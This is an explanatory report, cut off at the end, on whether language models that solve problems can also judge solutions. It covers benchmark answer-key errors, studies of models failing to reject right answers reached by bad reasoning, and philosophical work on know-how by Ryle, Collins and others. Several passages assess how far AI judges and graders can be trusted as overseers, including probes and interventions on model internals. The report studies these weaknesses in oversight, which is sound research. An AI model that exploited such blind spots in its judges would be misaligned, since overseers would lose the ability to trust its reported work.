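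GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers didn't match the key and the team counted them as errors. When the team looked more closely and consulted the contributing physicists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, GPT-6 Astra turned out to be right in every one of those cases. The physicists had failed to produce the right answers, but could confirm them once they knew from the disagreement where to look. A disagreement with a strong model is now a good reason to recheck the key. This can't expose every mistake, though, because a model that makes the same error as the expert will be marked correct.

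Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed answers that had been marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. In the three tests built from published exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 of these answers to flawed questions, wrong keys or faulty grading, and the other four to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key listed $\sqrt6P/18$, which is the same number. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

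The second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that remained, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. For four of the six tests, including this one, the physicists also reviewed only questions on which the model had failed every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that matched a wrong answer from the model. Still, a grader that fails to recognise two ways of writing the same number lacks some of the skill that the problem tests.

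Even a correct answer key usually covers only the final answer. *Hard2Verify* avoided this limit by having people mark every step. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and the strongest scored over 95%. Some of the right answers came with reasoning that did not support them. Comparing answers cannot reveal this, so anyone who wants to build on the derivation still has to read it.

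## Models that produce what they cannot judge

Since 2023, several studies have reported models that reliably find right answers but don't reliably judge other attempts. If judging takes less skill than producing, a model that can solve a problem should also be able to judge someone else's solution.

### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that people normally have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. Models learn directly from expert text and images, so they might learn to produce such work without understanding it. If $g$ measures how well someone produces and $u$ how well they understand, the hypothesis for a task $t$ is

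$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Longrightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\epsilon .$$

In words, a person who produces work as good as the model's will understand it noticeably better.

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model had to choose the right output from a list of candidates. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about something it had written.

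"The Generative AI Paradox" used a selective test to compare models with people at writing responses and at choosing the right response from several options. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and logical inference. Paid workers judged the models' responses and the human-written reference responses, then took the multiple-choice versions themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing, and on 7 of those, both models did.

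The results depended heavily on how the wrong summaries differed from the right one. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the others described different articles, but its score fell to 19% when they were subtly false, while people remained accurate. The researchers made the false summaries by swapping one or two details in the article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. People had written the right summaries, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own style.

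In the interrogative test, GPT-4 wrote about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. Some of the other examples are debatable, such as GPT-4's answer that the friends added the plumbing after the walls and roof. The story mentions them in that order, but the researchers marked the answer wrong because pipes usually run inside walls. They also assumed, without testing it, that people can answer nearly all such questions about their own writing. They did test people on the models' writing, and people answered more accurately than the models.

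For images, Midjourney drew the pictures and other models judged them, so these results don't show that any single model could draw what it couldn't judge. The judging models even scored higher at choosing between two pictures than Midjourney did at drawing them correctly, although guessing would have given them 50%. These results still fit the paradox hypothesis, which compares models with people, because people chose better than the judging models. A model can fit it while judging better than it produces.

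The first version of *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) also reports an exception. GPT-4 had to write text under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh is "beach" and tenth is "math". It was often better at judging whether its text followed the rules than at following them.

### Choosing among their own answers

Writing a summary and picking one from a list have different chance rates, which makes the scores hard to compare. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using the same answers for both measurements, so both scores had the same possible range. A model wrote several answers to each question. Its generation score was the average score of an answer picked at random, and its discrimination score was the average score of the answer the model picked.

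In tests of 14 models on school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, the models' own choices were significantly better than random ones in only two experiments. Both were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. The worst result was also on trivia, where the smallest Llama 2 model scored 37.1% with random picks and 20.2% with its own.

This is weaker evidence for a reverse gap than it looks. A difference of zero means a model chose no better than chance, not that it judges exactly as well as it generates. Choosing also can't help when all the answers agree, and GPT-4 already got 93.6% of the mathematics right, which left little room for improvement. Replies that didn't identify a choice got the score of the worst answer. This happened in fewer than 5% of cases in most experiments, but it could still matter because many of the differences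 were only a point or two.

Jiang and colleagues noticed that the strongest models gained slightly on nearly every task, and later results confirm this trend. In the video experiment, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose clearly better than chance, though another model had written the answers. The general claim that models cannot choose better than chance is no longer true.

### Defining a concept without being able to use it

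A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this assumption works for people. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding.

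An interpretation $f$ of a concept marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of examples $S$ such that any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ but not everywhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed on 40% of the examples they had to write and 40% of those they had to edit. They also misclassified about 27% of examples. The researchers report this rate as 55% because they doubled it so that guessing would count as 100%.

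So these models could define a concept without being able to apply it, but they weren't clearly worse at judging examples than at writing them. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-4o even judges correctly something it failed to produce. It explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly judges that the word doesn't rhyme.

Another of their tests comes closer to the reverse case. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30%, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason, did so 2% of the time or less. DeepSeek-R1 still misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples that people had supplied or collected, so a consistent model can be inaccurate. In another test, the models wrote their own questions with right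 and slightly wrong answers, and o3-mini's verdicts differed from the expected ones a third of the time.

The image result has changed too. *GENIUS* (2026) tested models that can both interpret and draw images, and turned the drawing tasks into questions about what the picture should show. The models often understood a request well enough to answer correctly, but then drew something that didn't fit it.

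### Right answers with bad reasoning

The best recent evidence for a reverse gap comes from Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, deleted a fact from the problem that the solution relied on, or replaced the argument with a circular one. A grader can't catch the resulting 1,001 flawed solutions by solving the problem and comparing answers.

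Nine models and 195 people solved problems and graded solutions:

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Reject a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4–99.9% |
| Reject bad reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2–83.4% |

On the last task, o1 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The early failure has shrunk a lot but not disappeared. The table's comparison with people is inexact, because people saw only the easier school problems, while the models also saw harder ones, on which the models graded worse.

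Some of the supposed errors may be disagreements about standards. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution correctly gives 40 miles remaining after the first stop, then gives 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but accepted the solution, as many teachers would. All the models did poorly on missing steps, and people scored close to chance. The instructions listed "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of the six sample gradings showed a missing step.

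Other grading errors are harder to excuse. In one problem, the student must find how many of Jeff's 60 toy vehicles are trucks if he has twice as many cars. The circular solution calls the number "axiomatically mandated to be 20" and cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with a valid equation that the student never wrote out or solved.

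Sun and colleagues suspected that correct final answers were misleading the graders, and tested this on four open models. They took flawed solutions with correct answers that a model had approved, raised the final answer by one, and recorded the model's internal activity as it read the new number. They then gave the model the original solution again, but substituted the recorded activity at the position of the answer. Although the text was unchanged, the model reversed its verdict in 52 to 86% of cases, which showed that its approval had depended largely on the answer.

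They also checked whether a model's internal states reflected a flaw that its verdict missed. In GPT-oss-20B, a probe distinguished sound from unsound reasoning with 89% accuracy in cases the model had graded correctly. Where the model had wrongly approved a solution, the probe did worse than chance, and training it on such cases raised its accuracy only to about chance. In the trivia experiments, by contrast, a probe found right answers that the model's own verdict had missed.

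### Why would a producer judge badly?

**Training rewards producing.** Developers usually reward models for right answers, not for spotting wrong ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained copies of three small Qwen2.5 models either only to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then had every copy judge solutions from another model:

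| Parameters | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve either left the two smaller models no better at judging or made them worse, as this explanation predicts. But the largest model's judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that better solving doesn't bring better judging is too strong. They did not test larger models.

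Training a model to judge doesn't guarantee that it will catch bad reasoning, either. Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score individual steps. It rejected 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers and bad reasoning. Developers often label training steps automatically, by having a model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can reach the right answer despite a gap or steps that are out of order, so bad steps may get good labels.

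Unfamiliar judging prompts may cause some of these errors, but they are unlikely to explain most of them. Jiang and colleagues doubled or tripled the number of worked examples and added explanations, but the Llama 2 chat models still gained little or nothing from choosing among their own answers. Sun and colleagues gave their open models a shorter prompt that told them to mark any solution with a logical gap as incorrect, even if its answer was right, but the failures persisted.

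**The wrong candidates are too close to the right ones.** When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, models were much better at choosing answers than at generating them. In mathematics, multiplying or dividing the wrong answers by 100 also improved their choices. Close candidates are still the more useful test for an overseer, because a capable model's wrong answers are rarely that far off.

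**The model may have memorised what it produced.** A model that can reproduce a memorised proof may still miss a gap in another copy of it. Sun and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely here, because the models did about equally well on material from a newer collection, ProcessBench. But only its solutions are newer. Its problems come from the same two sources as the rest, so the models may have seen the answers before. Still, memorisation can't explain strong solving in general, since GPT-6 Astra also solves unpublished physics problems.

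### Do the abilities come apart in both directions?

If some models can judge what they cannot produce and others can produce what they cannot judge, then neither ability is just a lesser degree of the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If judging took only a weaker grasp of a task than producing, any model that could produce could also judge, so a single producer that couldn't judge would refute the idea. If producing took the weaker grasp, every good judge could also produce, but the small model that ranked routes well never wrote a correct one.

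A simple program can have the ability to produce solutions or to judge them without having both. For example, a sudoku checker can't solve puzzles, and a program that prints a stored solution can't check one. There is good evidence that language models can judge outputs they can't produce, but the evidence that they can produce outputs they can't judge is much less clear.

The main difficulty is that Sun and colleagues scored solving by the final answer and grading by the reasoning. When only the final answer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones, the models are excellent at both solving and grading. A fairer comparison would also mark the reasoning in the models' own solutions. A model that skips steps in its own solutions and accepts skipped steps in other people's applies one standard consistently, even if that standard is too low.

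The results also fit a simpler account, in which some judgments are harder than others. Rejecting an answer that is a hundred times too large takes less skill than solving the problem, while noticing a gap in an argument for a true conclusion may take more. A model could then produce right answers and fail at the harder judgments even if it used the same ability for both. Chen and colleagues found that models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve (38.4% against 38.9% for the largest), which suggests that the abilities overlap. This is consistent with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that performing and judging performances draw on a single capacity, although the route experiment is hard to reconcile with that view.

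For oversight, whether a strong solver will catch a bad argument matters more than whether solving and judging are one ability or two. A developer can test this directly by giving a prospective judge unsound solutions that end in the right answer. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, gave full marks to one in six such solutions.

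## Ryle's view that a critic must know the craft

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that people use the same capacity to do something well and to judge how well others do it. If he was right, a competent critic of a craft must have at least some skill at it.

### Why the chess spectator must know how to play

Ryle makes this argument in the ninth section of the second chapter. He describes two people watching a game of chess, only one of whom knows how to play. Both see every move equally clearly, but only the one who knows the game can tell clever play from stupid play. Ryle asks what the other spectator lacks.

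Ryle rejects the answer that we understand a move by inferring the hidden thoughts behind it, as someone might infer from a railway signal that a lever has moved in the signal box. People can learn what signals indicate by watching the levers in signal boxes. But if minds are hidden as the ghost theory requires, nobody can look into another person's mind to learn which thoughts go with which moves. It would follow that no spectator has ever understood a game, which is absurd.

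Ryle answers that the spectator lacks know-how, the knowledge of how to do something. He says the same of other crafts, writing that a competent critic of prose style, experimental technique or embroidery "must at least know how to write, experiment or sew".

Ryle gives two reasons why a critic must know the craft. First, performers and critics use the same standards, since a spectator applauds or jeers by the same rules the player tries to follow. Second, know-how has many uses. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch, a simple knot for fastening a rope to a post, can use that knowledge to tie one, correct a slip, teach a pupil, criticise the pupil's movements, predict the result of a mistake, or work out from a bad knot what went wrong. Judging is another use of the same knowledge, so Ryle concludes that appreciating a performance takes the same type of capacity as giving one.

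The first reason is weaker than it looks, because two separate abilities can involve the same standard. Löwenstein (2017), in *Know-how as Competence*, points out that what makes a good assessment of football depends partly on the standards of football and partly on things like how much time and information the assessor has. He agrees with Ryle that a skilled performer must be able to assess performances, but denies that everyone who can assess them has the skill. His main evidence is that people can teach things they don't know how to do themselves, and teaching requires assessment.

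Löwenstein accepts that Ryle may be right about some activities, such as philosophy. A reader who can appreciate the force of Plato's arguments can already do part of what Plato did. Ryle is probably right about chess too. A position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so anyone who could reliably tell which was best could play well by judging each in turn. This doesn't work for embroidery, because knowing what a good stitch looks like doesn't give someone the manual skill to make it, or for long proofs, because there are far too many candidates to judge.

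### A sailor, a drama critic and a bad boxer

Ryle adds two provisos to his claim. One concerns a well-trained sailor boy who can tie complex knots and see whether someone else is tying them correctly, but probably can't describe in words how to tie them. In this report's terms, the boy can generate and verify but not critique, so a good judge needn't be able to say what is wrong.

The other proviso is that judging takes less competence than performing. A good drama critic may be a mediocre actor or playwright, and people can recognise genius without being geniuses themselves. Ryle adds that there would be no teachers or pupils if people could understand only what they could fully do.

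This proviso depends on know-how coming in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses this point as the "gradability argument". A person either knows that Sussex is an English county or doesn't, but can partly know how to play chess. An ordinary player can follow some of a champion's strategy without being able to anticipate the champion's next game.

Ryle never says how much competence a critic needs. Earlier in the chapter he describes a "Hamlet of the ring", a poor boxer who may still be a brilliant critic of boxing, and literary critics who set out admirable principles of style in terrible prose. These people aren't counterexamples, because they can at least box and write, but they show that his view requires little skill. Finding that a good judge performs badly is therefore no evidence against Ryle. Evidence against him would have to come from people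 who judge well but can't practise the craft at all.

### A sociologist who passed as a physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins comes close to being such a person. In 1972 he began studying physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade going to almost all their meetings. He learned to discuss their work with them, but he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to their papers or help build their equipment.

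In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, the sociologist Collins (2016) describes two tests of his understanding of the field. In an imitation game, someone answers questions while pretending to belong to a group, and judges try to tell them from a real member. In the first test, a gravitational wave physicist asked Collins and another physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers without names. Seven couldn't tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

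Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability "interactional expertise", which means mastering a field's language without practising the field. They say that conversation alone can't teach someone a practice, but can teach them to understand it well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. Imitation games support the idea that talk can teach a lot. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, and Collins attributes this to blind people having spent their lives among sighted people's conversation.

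Answering questions is a kind of generation, so the first test doesn't directly show that he could judge physics. The second one, with eight new questions, also tested his judging. Three specialists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his research, and Collins himself all wrote answers. Several groups then marked them without names, giving each person up to 32 points:

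| Who wrote the answers | Marks from four other specialists | Marks from two social scientists who knew the research | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from the sociologist himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| The sociologist himself | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

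Collins marked strictly, but he separated the specialists from the astronomers and astrophysicists by 10 points, slightly more than the 8 points by which the specialists themselves separated the two groups. The social scientists who knew his research also marked the specialists well above their own group, even though their group's answers had earned only 17 points. The other two social scientists could hardly tell the groups apart.

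Two physicists from other specialisms later marked the same answers. One gave the specialists clearly higher marks than everyone else, including Collins, and the other's marks were close to random. Both had training in physics that Collins lacked. Years of conversation with specialists may therefore prepare someone to judge their answers better than practical skill in a neighbouring field does. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of markers and one sociologist, who ran the test himself. The questions also required explanations in words, so the test doesn't show whether Collins could have checked a calculation.

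One of his mistakes shows a weakness of judging from conversation. He thought the specialists had wrongly answered a question about how going underground would help a future detector. He had learned that the main benefit was protection from the changing gravitational pull of moving air, which had been the accepted view ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem, but by then he was going to only about one meeting a year, and he had missed the change.

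Ryle could reply that Collins did have part of the craft, because physicists spend much of their time explaining and arguing. But this reply fits poorly with the same chapter, where Ryle says that a surgeon's skill works only through his hands, and not through "his tongue uttering medical truths". If the skill of building detectors is also in the hands, Collins had none of it and could still recognise good answers about detectors. Ryle could keep his view by counting talk about a craft as practising it, but then a critic of embroidery may need only to talk well about sewing.

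### Players, coaches and journalists

In sport it is easier to separate doing something from watching and discussing it. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten professional players with ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Everyone watched films of free throws, half of which went in. The films stopped after 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, and the ball left the shooter's hand at about 0.8 seconds. Viewers predicted the result by answering "in", "out" or "I don't know".

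| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share right when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

(The last two columns follow from the first two.) The watchers and novices could decline to predict, so their scores of about 40% don't mean they did worse than guessing. But the coaches and journalists, who watched about eight hours of basketball a week, didn't make significantly more correct predictions than the novices. The players' advantage was greatest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, which suggests they could read the shooter's body movements.

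In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement while people watched shots, and measured how strongly a hand muscle that moves the little finger responded. As the ball left the shooter's hand, the muscle responded more to shots that would miss than to shots that would go in, but only in the players. The only difference the researchers found between the shooter's good and bad throws at that moment was the angle of the little finger. This is some evidence that players use their shooting skill when they watch a shot.

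These results fit Ryle's view, since predicting is on his list of ways to exercise know-how. But they don't show that someone has to play to judge. Half of the watchers were coaches, who had all played and had stopped an average of 9.4 years earlier. The study gives only a combined score for coaches and journalists, so we can't tell whether the coaches did better. People who are good at reading movements may also be more likely to become professionals. And a coach's job is to judge technique over many shots, which a split-second prediction doesn't test.

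The novices made almost no mistakes on the longest films, which showed the ball close to the basket. People can see that a shot has missed without knowing how to shoot, so judging the result can take no skill even if judging the movement takes a lot.

### Detecting correctness without appreciating it

Checkers that apply fixed rules, such as Lean's kernel, judge results. The kernel can recognise valid proofs but cannot find them, so if it counts as a critic of mathematics, Ryle was wrong that a critic must know the craft.

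Ryle would probably reply that the kernel detects correctness without appreciating anything. He says similarly that a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly satisfy standards without applying them. Someone who applies a standard is ready to notice and correct lapses, build on successes and learn from other people's examples. Likewise, a child who recites the answer to a multiplication problem by rote isn't calculating it.

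Ryle can't explain the difference by saying that a person has an inner feeling of appreciation and the kernel doesn't, because that would bring back the "ghost in the machine" he rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that it is a mistake to read him as a behaviourist in today's sense, but he does hold that claims about skill are testable claims about what someone could or would do. To tell whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or luck, we look at his next few shots, how he copes when the wind changes, and the advice he gives his neighbour. A drunk who makes a brilliant chess move is lucky, not skilled, if he couldn't explain it and wouldn't applaud the same move by another player.

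The small sudoku at the start of this report gives a simple test of this kind. Suppose a player writes a 2 in the bottom right corner. No row, column or box has a repeated digit yet, so a program that looks only for repeats finds nothing wrong. But the bottom row now needs a 1 in its third square, and the third column already has a 1. Someone who knows how to solve sudokus can see, before any digit repeats, that the player will get stuck.

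The reply saves Ryle's view but greatly weakens it. Ryle can now claim only that appreciation takes skill, not that correct judgment does, and an accurate verdict no longer proves appreciation. A mathematician who wants to know whether a proof is valid can rely on the kernel even though it appreciates nothing. The reply also risks circularity. If Ryle could dismiss every unskilled judge as a mere detector, no evidence could count against him. To avoid this, he has to say in advance what else a judge with real appreciation could do.

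It is harder to dismiss the small language model that ranked Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly but never wrote one. Nobody gave it the rule, and it ranked routes through graphs it had never seen, so it hadn't just memorised the answers. But ranking pairs of routes is only one exercise, so Ryle could still say that nobody knows whether the model has part of the skill or is only a detector.

### What the view predicts for models

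Suppose a model reliably tells good solutions from bad ones without an answer key, but hardly ever writes a good one itself. If its judging involves appreciation, Ryle's view predicts that the model has part of the skill of solving, and that this will show in other exercises from the clove-hitch list. For sudoku, these might be:

- **Predicting.** Shown an early mistake, such as the 2 in the corner, the model can tell where the solver will get stuck.
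- **Correcting.** Given a grid with a few wrong digits, the model can find and replace them without solving the puzzle again from scratch.
- **Teaching.** A weaker solver improves after seeing examples or hints that the model has chosen.

A fair test needs a comparison model that solves equally few puzzles but judges them badly. Otherwise, success at correcting might reflect only the little solving ability that both models have. If Ryle is right, the better judge should also be better at some of the other exercises. If it isn't better at any of them, either it is a mere detector or good judging doesn't require the skill. In the training experiment, models that had learned only to judge solved about as many problems as models that had learned only to solve. This result is encouraging for Ryle, but those models could already solve some of the problems before the training.

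The provisos limit what Ryle's view predicts. A model that can't explain what is wrong with a solution isn't a counterexample, given the example of the sailor boy, and neither is a model that solves almost no problems, given the example of the drama critic. A model's mistakes may even be evidence of partial skill. Ryle notes that only someone who knows some Russian can misunderstand a Russian sentence, rather than simply fail to understand it. Similarly, a model that rejects a sound proof because it has confused one standard argument with another shows more grasp of mathematics than one that rejects proofs at random.

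For an overseer, Ryle's most useful example is the marksman who still hits the target when the wind changes. Similarly, a trained judge that has part of the skill should cope better with unfamiliar mistakes than one that has only learned what the usual mistakes look like. If so, a developer could use tests of predicting and correcting to decide how far to trust a judge on mistakes nobody thought to include in its accuracy test.

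## The ski instructor who cannot do the stunts

Ryle's drama critic can act and write at least a little, but other philosophers have described people who seem to know exactly how to do something they can't do at all. *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001) gives the best-known example. It suggests that a ski instructor may know how to perform a complex stunt without being able to do it.

In the essay collection *Knowing How*, Bengson and Moffett (2012) describe Pat, a ski instructor who has taught complex stunts for twenty years and is considered the best at teaching them. He is an accomplished skier, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. His students have won medals in international competitions and skied in the Olympics.

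Pat is an **unable knower**, someone said to know how to do something they can't do. A language model that grades proofs well but can't write them seems a lot like him. If Pat really knows how to do the stunts, then good judging may show that a model knows how to do a task, even if it always fails at it.

### What people say about Pat

In 2005 the philosopher Alva Noë predicted that most English speakers would not agree that such an instructor knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them. John Bengson, Marc Moffett and Jennifer Wright tested this in a 2009 survey. *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) reports that 81% of the 190 people who read about Pat judged both that he knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them.

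The survey also described three other people. Wallbridge, in *Subject-Specific Intellectualism*, gives the results for all four:

| Character | Able to do it? | What most people said |
|---|---|---|
| Pat, the ski instructor | No | Knows how (92%) |
| Jane, a skater who knows what a jump with five turns requires but can't land it yet | No | Knows how (87%) |
| Sally, a hiker who mistakes an avalanche for a flood and escapes by making swimming motions | Yes, by luck | Doesn't know how (88%) |
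| Irina, a skater who has the wrong idea of a jump but always lands it because of a neurological fault | Yes, reliably | Doesn't know how (87%) |

In all four cases, most people based their answer on what the person understood, not on what the person could do.

Later studies gave less clear-cut results. In 2015 Ian Harmon and Zachary Horne had people read a story about an instructor called Patrick, who taught either skiing or chess. He was an excellent performer in some versions and a terrible one in others. After a delay, the readers had to say which sentences had appeared in the story. They were more likely to report having read that Patrick knew how to do the stunts, or play chess, if he was a good performer in their version. No version contained that sentence, so the readers had apparently inferred his know-how from his ability.

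A third group, Gonnerman, Mortensen and Robbin, told people stories about a skater and varied her knowledge and ability separately. People tended to say that she knew how to do a jump if she had either one. When the story was about a schoolboy doing fractions, they required both before saying he knew how. Wallbridge suspects that the fractions story confused them, since it is hard to imagine a boy who knows the procedure but always gets the wrong result.

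### Knowledge of facts or a kind of ability

Philosophers disagree about what it is to know how to do something. **Intellectualism** holds that know-how is knowledge of facts or a similar state, such as understanding a way to do the thing. **Anti-intellectualism** holds that know-how is a kind of ability, so knowing how to swim is, roughly, being able to swim.

Pat's case seems to support intellectualism. He knows a great deal about the stunts, and being unable to do them doesn't reduce that knowledge. An anti-intellectualist has to either deny that he knows how to do them or find some relevant ability that he has.

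Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, also argue from practice. A skater who can't yet do a jump has to practise it, and they ask what she could be practising if she didn't already know how to do it. The argument is not very convincing, because a beginner can practise with only a rough idea of the goal and learn the rest from failed attempts.

A more useful observation in the same paper is that "she knows how to do the jump, but she can't do it" sounds fine, while "she knows how to add, but she can't add" sounds wrong. Bengson and Moffett explain this by saying that know-how requires understanding. Nobody understands addition without being able to do at least some simple sums, but a person can understand a jump without being able to do it.

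People can also know how to do a mental task without being able to do it. They think someone could know how to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a difficult result in logic, without being able to complete the proof. But this person would have to understand what a proof is, and that may require being able to do simple ones. The same reasoning suggests a test for models. If a model knows how to solve hard sudokus but can't solve them, it should at least be able to solve easy ones.

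Intellectualism has a problem too, because knowing the facts often isn't enough to know how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimming teacher who points at a swimmer and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil correctly believes this but might still drown after jumping in.

Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil knows the right fact but doesn't think of it in the right way. They compare the pupil with John, who sees himself in a mirror with his trousers on fire, but takes the mirror for a window and the man for someone else. He believes that *that man's* trousers are on fire but not that *his own* are, though they are the same trousers. Just as John needs to think of the man as himself, the pupil needs to think of the swimmer's movements practically, as something to carry out. Philosophers call this a **practical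 mode of presentation**, and Stanley and Williamson say it involves certain complex dispositions to act.

Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, doubts that this solves the problem. Someone using a hammer can think "this is how to use it" and someone watching can think "that is how to use it", but it isn't clear what makes only the first thought practical. The feeling of the body moving can't be the difference, because people also know how to solve puzzles, which needn't involve any movement. Remembering what the action was like can't be the difference either, because a man who learned to wiggle his ears years ago may have forgotten how it felt and still know how to do it.

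Glick's more important objection is that even if people who know how to use a hammer do think about it in a special way, they may be able to think that way only because they already know how to use it. If so, the special way of thinking can't explain their know-how.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a clearer version, proposed by the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, in which a practical way of thinking resembles a computer program. It breaks a task into steps basic enough for the person to carry out, and specifies how to combine them. This explains what the pupil at the pool lacks. But anyone who has such a program for a task can do the task, so Pat can't have one for the stunts. Intellectualists who explain know-how this way can no longer use Pat as evidence that know-how doesn't require ability.

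### How one could do it and how he could do it

Barker argues that Pat never supported Stanley and Williamson's theory in the first place. They noticed that "Pat knows how to do the stunt" can mean several things, including these two:

- Pat knows how *one* could do the stunt.
- Pat knows how *he* could do the stunt.

Stanley and Williamson built their theory on the second meaning. Pat knows how in this sense only if he knows that some particular way of doing the stunt is a way for *him* to do it. Barker thinks people credit Pat with know-how only in the first sense. He knows how his students could do the stunts, and his job doesn't depend on whether the same method would work for him. Barker likewise knows how one makes coffee on a professional espresso machine, but says nobody should trust her with one.

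The story gives no reason why Pat can't do the stunts, and Barker argues that any reason would be a problem for the example. If his skis have been broken for years, he may well know a way for him to do the stunts, but he also has the ability and only lacks equipment. If he has severe arthritis, he does seem to lack the ability, but then there is no way for him to do the stunts, so he can't know one.

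Bengson and Moffett anticipated part of this objection. They compare Pat with Albert, an unathletic scientist who has studied the mechanics of skiing and knows which muscles a skier has to contract, and when. Albert knows how one does the stunts, but Pat seems to know something he doesn't, which Bengson and Moffett say is how *to* do them. On their account, know-how is a state that can guide someone, not necessarily the person in that state, in doing the thing successfully and on purpose. Pat has know-how because a student in the same state could use it to land the stunt.

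Barker replies that Albert qualifies too. He could ski down a slope thinking "contract this muscle now", and a student who learned what he knows might well benefit. Albert would ski badly, but Pat can't do the stunts either. If Pat counts as a knower on Bengson and Moffett's account, so does Albert, which they don't want.

According to Barker, Pat seems to know more than Albert for two reasons, neither of which supports Bengson and Moffett. The first is that Pat would probably come closer to landing the stunt if he tried, which is a difference in ability. The second is that Pat knows how to teach. Barker points out that Ryle counted this as separate know-how, because good advice also takes the ability to abstract, express and impress.

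The argument about Albert is weaker than the one about the two meanings. Pat can presumably watch a failed attempt and see which of many small faults caused it, and nothing in the story suggests that Albert can. This ability is different from being able to do the stunts or explain things well. Barker could call it knowledge of how one does the stunts, but it would have to be much richer than Albert's. A model that judges other models' work needs this ability most.

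### A pianist without hands and a skater with a useful fault

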